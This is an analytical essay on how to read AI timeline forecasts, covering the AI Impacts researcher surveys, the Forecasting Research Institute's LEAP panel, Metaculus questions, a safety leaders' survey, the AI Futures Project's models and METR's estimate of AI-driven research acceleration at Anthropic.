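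For a one-sentence summary of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski suggests saying that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. These two dates are harder to fit in a headline than "2047", but readers are much less likely to misread them.

### Tasks and occupations

Whether the question asks about every *task* (HLMI) or every *occupation* (FAOL) changes the forecast date more than any other choice in the survey. In 2023, the forecast probability reached 50% by 2047 for HLMI and by 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years.

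In principle, there should be almost no gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can already do every occupation, or are close to it. Differences between respondents don't explain the gap either, because AI Impacts chooses at random which questions each respondent sees. Those asked about tasks should therefore not differ on average from those asked about occupations.

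One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI, which would push their dates later.

It can't push them nearly far enough. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Suppose the two events are the same and disruption is the whole difference. Suppose also that a disruption always prevents full automation within the 20 years. Then the chance of a disruption, *d*, has to satisfy

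30% × (1 − *d*) = 2%

which makes *d* about 93%. Researchers would have to be nearly sure that science is heading for disaster within two decades. Medians don't multiply this neatly, but the answer is so far from plausible that the instruction can explain only a small part of the gap.

The order of the questions may explain more of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when several specific occupations will be automated. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace surgeons for sixty years can't consistently say that they will replace everybody in twenty. Respondents who get the HLMI question see no such list, so they have to think of the hardest task themselves, and they may not try very hard.

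The words "task" and "occupation" could also affect the answers by themselves. "Task" suggests something short and contained, such as summarizing a report or folding a shirt, and AI researchers spend their careers watching machines get better at such things. "Occupation" suggests a whole working life, with clients, responsibility and unexpected problems, and may also lead people to think about whether hospitals and courts would accept a machine. Both questions include an instruction to ignore acceptance and consider only what is feasible, but people don't always follow instructions.

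AI Impacts could test these explanations by putting the sentence about disruption before both questions, or by asking some respondents about all occupations before they see the list. For now, the order and wording of the questions look like the most likely explanations, but no one knows how much each contributes.

Adamczewski merges the two questions because he concludes that they ask about the same thing in different ways. One could object that this averages two answers that can't both be right. He partly concedes this, writing that a purist might say expert opinion on the matter is "undefined or unstable", because a respondent's forecast depends so much on how the question is worded. In other words, many researchers may not have a date in mind until somebody asks, and then they base one on whatever the question suggests.

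The FAOL answers are also split, which a single date can't convey. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The average reaches 50% in 2116 roughly because it combines two groups, not because a typical researcher sees even odds by then. One group is nearly certain that FAOL will arrive long before 2116, and the other thinks it will take centuries, if it happens at all.

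Another, more practical argument for merging is that if AI Impacts publishes two dates, people will repeat the one they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic works that cite the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date (2047), one gave both dates, none gave only the FAOL date (2116), and the other 13 gave neither. The sample is small, but it fits with how often 2047 comes up in the debate and how rarely 2116 does. Anyone who sees 2047 by itself should know that the same researchers gave a date in the next century when asked in a slightly different way.

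### The chance of an early date

The midpoint in 2047 sounds like a rebuttal to people who warn about the next three years. But the same curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and a reader can work out roughly what it implies for the years between. Suppose the yearly risk, or hazard rate, *h*, stays constant from 2027 to 2047. The chance that HLMI has not arrived then falls from 90% to 50% over 20 years:

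0.9 × (1 − *h*)²⁰ = 0.5

This makes *h* about 2.9%. The chance by 2030 is therefore

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.029)³ = 17.6%

A straight line between the two points would give 16%. The constant rate is probably more accurate, because it also gives a 20% chance by 2031, the same year Adamczewski finds for the 20% point on the published curve.

People quote this survey to show that researchers expect HLMI around mid-century, but the researchers' average forecast also gave it about a one-in-six chance of arriving by 2030. The claim that HLMI *could* arrive by 2030 is therefore consistent with the survey, while someone who says it probably will is far more confident than the average forecast.

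The 17.6% needs some care, however. It was a forecast from October 2023, and some of the years it covers have passed without HLMI. If about 7.5 points of the probability belonged to the time before the end of 2026, a person who has kept the same curve ever since should now say

(17.6 − 7.5) ÷ (100 − 7.5) = 11%

In practice hardly anyone would have kept the same curve, because three years of progress in AI are also evidence. Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated that progress, which would push the figure back up. The calculation only shows that a reader can't reuse an old probability without updating it.

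The 17.6% figure for 2030 is also an average. A minority with very high probabilities raises the early part of the curve, so the typical respondent would have given a lower figure. It also applies only to tasks. For occupations, the 2023 survey's forecast didn't reach 10% until 2037.

### Surveys about slowing down

A survey can also ask researchers what they want to happen, and the press may report the answer as a forecast. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems.

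This may be support for the early warnings, but a researcher can want AI companies to slow down without expecting anything dramatic by 2029. She might think that superintelligence is thirty years off and that the world needs all thirty to prepare, or she may be worried about something else. In the 2023 survey, the midpoint for HLMI was 2047, but more than half of the respondents thought that AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and AI could worsen all three without being able to do every task.

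"Slowing or stopping" also combines two groups, so someone who wants six more months of safety testing before each release and someone who wants a permanent ban would both count toward the majority. To use the result as evidence about timing, a reader would need the exact wording of the options, any question that asked for a date, the number of people invited and the share who replied.

The number of replies alone is a poor guide to a survey's reliability. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by a team at University College London, reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which the team believes is the largest so far. The team wanted to study attitudes and find out whether the public debate reflects what researchers think. The survey has about 50% more respondents than the 2023 ESPAI. But according to AI Impacts,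 only 4% of the people contacted took part, compared with 15% for the ESPAI, and the team left out about a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts runs the ESPAI, so its account of a rival survey calls for some caution. Still, with a 4% response rate, the results depend more heavily on who chose to reply than they would at 15%, however many people took part.

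## Reading the panels of experts and superforecasters

Dates may move between two AI Impacts surveys because different people responded, rather than because experts changed their minds. A panel avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts gave the 2050 date for AGI.

Surveying the same people again could also show whether they keep pushing their forecasts back. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the possibility that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. The researchers in the 2023 survey put HLMI 24 years away, and LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away in 2026. That may be a coincidence, and a single survey can't settle it. But if the same panelists say 2051 next year and 2052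 the year after, readers will have good reason to suspect this tendency.

### How LEAP works

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025. It sends out five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The team wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so many of them don't build AI. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament about world events.

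Each question has a rule for deciding the answer later, using either outside data or the panelists' own votes. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The team awards these with a proper scoring rule, which grades probabilities so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. But a prize for accuracy can do little to improve a forecast about 2050, because nobody will know for decades who was right. AI Impacts, by contrast, pays its respondents the same amount whatever they answer.

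Panelists also explain their answers in writing. They wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Two people may give the same date for quite different reasons, and AI Impacts' combined curves can't show this.

Like the big surveys, LEAP has trouble getting experts to reply. About 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the team's lists completed a survey, or 7%, which is less than half of AI Impacts' 15%. (Others among the 339 probably joined on an invitee's recommendation.) Among people in industry, only 3.5% did. Of the first survey's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of the people the team set out to reach. Staff of the top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% instead of 18%. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented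 groups and less to the others, the main results barely changed. As with AI Impacts' demographic comparisons, this is reassuring only about the traits they measured.

Some experts also drop out between waves. The number completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. To measure how experts changed their minds, the institute therefore has to compare only the people who answered both times.

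### The question about AGI

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it is that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. If it does, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

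The question used the institute's definition of AGI given earlier, an affordable commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at desk work. The baseline was how professionals performed in 2025. A footnote in the institute's post instead describes the test as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is a higher bar and leaves out the cost limit. The version with the cost limit is the one to quote, since the institute presents it as the question's definition.

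The vote lets panelists use their judgment instead of a fixed list of tests, which can go out of date, and which a system might pass in full without anyone wanting to call it AGI. But this means that the panelists are predicting each other's opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects the technology in 2045, and expects her colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2050. The vote also needs a panel, and many of the experts who would sit on one in 2050 are still at school.

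The institute misreported the answers to an earlier LEAP question of this kind. In the first wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", they would also be certain that most of the panel wouldn't, and none of them would have given a probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its report, and a commenter under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted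 that it had changed that post too. The AGI question avoids the mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority.

### From a conditional date to an ordinary median

The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. To get an ordinary forecast, a reader has to multiply each percentage by the 80% chance that this happens:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
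|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches

50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%

This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the date should be about halfway between 2050 and 2065, around 2057. The same multiplication for superforecasters gives 40% by 2047, so their overall median must also be later than the published one.

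The seven-year correction is small compared with the experts' own range of 2039 to 2065. It would be much larger if they had been less sure that AGI will arrive this century. If they had put that chance at 60% instead of 80%, the overall chance of AGI by 2065 would be only 45%, so the median date would fall after 2065. If they had put it below 50%, there would be no median date before 2100, though the institute could still have published "2050".

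The 40% and the 2057 are rough, because the expert with the median probability may not be the expert with the median date. Here are three invented panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | If so, by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Chloe | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' own overall chances is 20%. With other invented panelists, the product could be too low instead. The institute could avoid this error by multiplying each person's two estimates first and then taking the median.

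The Forecasting Research Institute did a similar calculation in the next wave, when it asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Dividing the medians gives AI 67% of the risk. The institute also calculated the share separately for each respondent, and the median of those shares was 67% too. This match is mildly encouraging for the AGI figures, although dividing the medians might not work as well for them.

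In that wave, the median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and a 50% chance that, if this happens, it will happen by 2035. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore about 31%. Most forecasters had in mind AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, which are much milder than a takeover.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Christiano's 15% over three years is fifty times the 2030 figure. His event is broader, since people could lose control of AI without a tenth of them dying, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Different views about how fast AI will advance don't fully explain it either. When the institute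 told experts to assume that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, their median forecast for such a catastrophe was still only 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

### How the same people changed their minds

So far the institute has used LEAP's main advantage on a question about AI's impact, which it asked in the first wave, in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026. Panelists estimated how likely AI is to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

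The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both 2025 and 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Superforecasters most often picked level 7 as the most likely in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. The share of experts who picked level 8 grew from 38% to 53%.

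The averages don't show that participants moved in both directions. While 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, but some of them may still have changed their minds a good deal, because one level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. A survey of new people each year could have found the same small rise in the average, but it would not have shown that some people had become less impressed by AI.

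The post is titled *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the repeated question was about AI's impact. A panelist could decide that AI will matter more by 2040 without changing her date for AGI. Until the institute asks the AGI question again, nobody can tell whether its experts are changing that date.

The latest wave with published results appears to be the tenth, which ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers life expectancy, economic growth and similar benefits, and does not repeat the AGI question. The 2050 date therefore doesn't reflect how experts reacted to the events of the autumn, including the wave of AI proofs in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium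 Prize problem by 2040. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected that proof in 2035. Todd, who sits on the panel, had already found in October that AI was beating most of the panel's short-range forecasts. These results have probably moved some experts' dates for AGI, but a proof is a long way from doing every desk job, and the size of any shift is a guess until the panel answers again.

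### Metaculus and its two kinds of AGI

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. On a question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve, and the site combines the curves into a community forecast that gives more weight to recent ones. The forecast can therefore change within days of news, while LEAP's panelists can update their answers only when they are surveyed again. But Metaculus has no fixed panel, so when the forecast date moves, people may have changed their minds or different people may have taken part.

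The Metaculus community's date for the "first general AI system" has moved so much that anyone who quotes it should say when they looked. In early 2025 it was April 2030, according to the page for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By late February 2026 it was April 2033, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, and in mid-March it was September 2032. A list of Metaculus questions from around the middle of 2026 gives November 2030, more than two years earlier than the February date, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. These figures, too, come from before the autumn.

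It is tempting to set 2030 against LEAP's 2050 and conclude that the two groups disagree by twenty years. But Metaculus has its own test, under which a single system must do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges are trying to unmask it, and can send it images and audio as well as text
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, given suitable robot hardware
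- score at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, known as MMLU
- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first try

The exam questions are no longer much of an obstacle. A separate Metaculus question about them, isinlor's *AI competence in diverse fields of expertise* (2020), resolved in June 2025. The model car is harder for today's AI, and LEAP's definition has no equivalent because it excludes physical work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that the Metaculus test is too strict in requiring physical work and too lax because all four tasks are short. A system could pass them and still be unable to do most remote jobs, which can require weeks of work on one project. LEAP's definition requires the ability to do those jobs, so an AI could meet either definition without meeting the other.

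The definitions can't explain the whole difference, though, because other groups have used the Metaculus test and given very different dates. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on that definition. A year later Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with much more interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out in between, and Samotsvety's own forecast had moved earlier since 2022, so some of the gap reflects what happened between the two forecasts. Another reason, according to 80,000 Hours, is that the 2022 superforecasters knew less about AI, while Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd were probably unusually interested in it to begin with. A superforecaster's record doesn't settle which group to trust. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the tournament where the 33 gave their forecasts, warns that nobody has tested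 superforecasters on questions that run for decades.

Metaculus also has an easier version of the question, about "weakly general" AI. According to The Decoder in 2023, the tasks included solving the math part of a US college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Metaculus community then expected such a system by January 2026. By mid-2026, the forecast had moved to September 2027. On a further question, forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI.

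Adding those two figures puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first general AI. One reason may be that the superintelligence question doesn't require a system to build a model car, as the general AI question does. Another is that adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Some forecasters may also be using their own idea of AGI instead of the official test. Someone who says that Metaculus forecasts AGI in 2027 is probably quoting the weak version, which a system could satisfy without being able to do an office job.

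## Reading the forecasts of safety specialists and AI companies

People who have made AI safety their career are far more interested in AI than even the Metaculus crowd, which is itself unusually interested. They give some of the earliest dates of any expert group, and most of the 2026 warnings of early arrival came from them.

### A survey of safety leaders

In February 2026, people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security answered a survey on AGI and its dangers. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small, invitation-only event for leaders in the field of existential risk, which studies threats that could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's control of its future. The organizers published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them:

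| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14%–50% | 5%–95% |

(Only 48 people answered the first question.)

The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. This is close to AI Impacts' wording for the full automation of labor (FAOL), which AI researchers dated to 2116. The safety leaders' date of 2033 looks extreme next to that. But the same researchers' average forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about an 18% chance by 2030, and the safety leaders' 25% looks only a little early by comparison. How unusual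 the leaders seem therefore depends largely on which of the researchers' two inconsistent answers a reader compares them with.

The definition includes physical jobs, and several respondents said this pushed their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only desk work, so if both groups had used the same definition, the gap between these leaders and LEAP's experts, who said 2050, would probably be a bit wider than 17 years.

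The obvious objection is selection bias. Someone who decided years ago that AGI was a century away had little reason to go into AI safety, and someone who worries mainly about biased algorithms would probably not attend a summit on existential risk. One critic guessed that the invited group represents perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk, and complained that organizers invite people who broadly agree and then report that leaders agree. The organizers accepted part of this criticism, and had already warned that their sample probably leans toward people who take the risks seriously.

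This makes the survey a bad guide to what AI experts in general believe. The leaders could still be right, because anyone who studied the evidence and found early dates convincing would probably end up among them. They have certainly thought about the question more than most of AI Impacts' respondents.

Half of the leaders put their midpoint between 2031 and 2036. This narrow range shows that they agree with each other, but each of them can still be very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

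### Targets and statements from AI companies

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which matches the 18 months that Christiano mentioned in September. But a target is different from a median forecast, because a company may set an ambitious date that it expects to miss in order to motivate staff and attract investors. OpenAI could also reasonably call a system an automated researcher before it met the AI Futures Project's test for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which must be better than a team of the world's best human researchers.

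*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must see or expect overall AI progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the automation of research, rather than extra computing power, explains the difference.

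Companies use these filings to list anything that might go wrong, so that investors can't complain later, and "may" commits Anthropic to very little. However, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

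Researchers at the AI companies often give early dates in private too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that some researchers its forecasters respect expect automated research sooner than the forecasters do. The forecasters give these views a little weight. They sensibly argue that if nobody at the companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favor.

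### How the AI Futures Project calculates a date

The AI Futures Project is the best-known source of very early dates, and it explains in detail where they come from. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the forecasts with Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and others. Their method has roughly six steps:

1. They combine the computing power that goes into training with the improvements in algorithms. The result is a single quantity called effective compute. If a company trains on twice as much computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold.
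2. They estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. To do this they take something measurable that grows as AI improves, and extend its trend until it reaches a level at which AI could replace a company's software engineers.
3. They estimate how quickly AI gains "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. A company with perfect automated coders would still need people to decide what to code, so an SAR requires taste as well.
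4. They add the feedback loop that Christiano describes, along with the obstacles that could stall it. In the model the loop starts gradually, as AI takes over more of the coding and the choice of experiments.
5. Each forecaster gives a range of plausible values for every uncertain number. A computer runs the model many times with values from these ranges, and the dates from all the runs form a probability curve.
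6. Each forecaster then adjusts the curve by judgment.

The last step can change a forecast substantially. In August 2026, Halstead's version of the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland usually moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for the chance that a shortage of good training data slows progress.

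For the second step, the project at first relied entirely on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR gives AI agents a set of mostly software tasks, estimates how long each would take a human professional, and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and twenty minutes. It found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days if the trend starts in 2024.

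These measurements are rough. The plausible range for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to more than twelve, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The newest models could already do almost everything in the set, so further improvement is hard to measure.

The forecasters also have to decide what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and they disagree enormously. In the December 2025 version, Kokotajlo required three years, at an 80% success rate, while Lifland required about 130 years. To get from one to the other takes

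log₂(130 ÷ 3) = 5.4 doublings

Both of them assumed 5.5 months per doubling, so this comes to about two and a half years, roughly the gap between their median dates at the time. The effect would be smaller if the doublings sped up, which their model allows. No experiment can yet show who is right, because nobody has built an AI that replaces a company's software engineers.

A physicist who commented on AI Futures Project's December post objected to the assumption that AI time horizons will double faster and faster. The forecasters had argued that an AI able to outperform people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually curve sharply upward. The physicist countered that any real system is finite, and that an AI would be superhuman once it could do what an engineer does in a whole career, perhaps ten years of solid work. Kokotajlo defended the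 upward curve but agreed that a steady trend with a lower requirement was also reasonable, and said anyone can enter those settings in the model. A steady trend makes the forecast date for the Automated Coder later and a lower requirement makes it earlier, so the two changes partly cancel out.

Another reader thought the dates might be too late, because METR tests models with basic tools and a company would build better tools. The forecasters replied that METR had since tried other tools and become more confident in its results. They still considered the concern valid, but had left it out because they didn't expect it to matter much.

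### A calculation with coding speedups

In August 2026 the project added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, starts from how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. At a speedup of 2x, programmers get twice as much done as they would without AI. The method assumes that the gain above 1x (no speedup) keeps doubling at a steady rate.

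Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a speedup of 2x in August 2026, a doubling every five months, and 20x as the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder. The gain above 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

This puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. Anyone can repeat the calculation with other numbers:

| What changes | Months from August 2026 | Date |
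|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | May 2028 |
| Today's speedup is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Today's speedup is 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder requires 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The 4x figure comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, and the 1.04x figure is the low end of what METR found in a controlled trial with software developers. Choosing one over the other moves the date by more than two and a half years, while raising the requirement from 20x to 32x adds less than four months.

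Neither source is reliable. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and METR's own past research on how badly people judge their speedups. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said it believes the trial, by contrast, probably underestimated the gain from AI, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

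Kokotajlo replies that exaggeration in the staff survey matters less for the trend than for the level. Anthropic's employees reported a gain of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. If they always overstate the gain by the same factor, its growth rate is still right. That is a fair point if the exaggeration stays constant, but it might grow, since people who hear every week that AI is transforming their work may become more generous in their estimates. He used a doubling time of five months, longer than the 3.5 months he got from the survey after a correction, partly because Lifland and another researcher he respects thought growth was slower.

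Kokotajlo was struck that he got about the same date from time horizons, coding speedups and revenue. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the uncertain numbers in all three. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple speedup calculation before he set his own values for it.

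### How the dates have moved

The project's dates have moved both later and earlier since it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027:

| Published | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
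| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The first row surprises many people because the forecasters' medians for the events of *AI 2027* were all later than 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal forecast, but that his median slipped to 2028 while they were writing. The other authors had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that things would go more slowly in about four out of five cases.

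In December 2025 the dates moved later mainly because the team had rebuilt its forecasting model. Kokotajlo wrote that the new model clashed with his intuition, and that he went with it because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. Within four months, new data undid much of this change. METR's revised measurements showed faster growth, and new AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 continued the trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he requires from three years to one. With a doubling every four months, that cut alone makes the date about six months earlier.

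By August the forecasters could also compare *AI 2027* with more than a year of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and they later raised the estimate to 75%. Kokotajlo treated this as another reason to expect the Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

The August update also changed what the forecasts mean. Until then the team had been vague about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and some members had assumed that nobody would. The team decided to make every forecast from August onward conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

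The SAR in the last row of the table is more advanced than the Automated Coder in the row above because it also needs research taste, so it should arrive later, or at the earliest at about the same time. In August Kokotajlo, then the team's most aggressive forecaster, gave the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

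### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November change was a report METR published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to the end of October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

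They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests into one number. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, says that AECI grew about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast. METR's 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, which accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that METR analyzed them the wrong way. When METR tried other reasonable methods, such as different assumptions about how hard each test is, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

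The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to do well on tests than its competitors' models.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a third explanation in a note from November 2026. OpenAI's progress on a public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, in a doubling that looks much the same. Nostalgebraist asks why this shouldn't be the same improvement in training, arriving a year later at a different company. Nobody thinks AI agents caused OpenAI's jump, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

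METR's account allows for this. METR says causes other than AI probably contributed to the speedup when it began in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The two explanations imply different trends in 2027. If Anthropic caught up on a training method, its scores should keep rising at about the new rate, or more slowly as the method's gains run out. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the scores should rise faster and faster.

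The reasons for the 80% are mostly secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to say when a conclusion depended on something it couldn't publish, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

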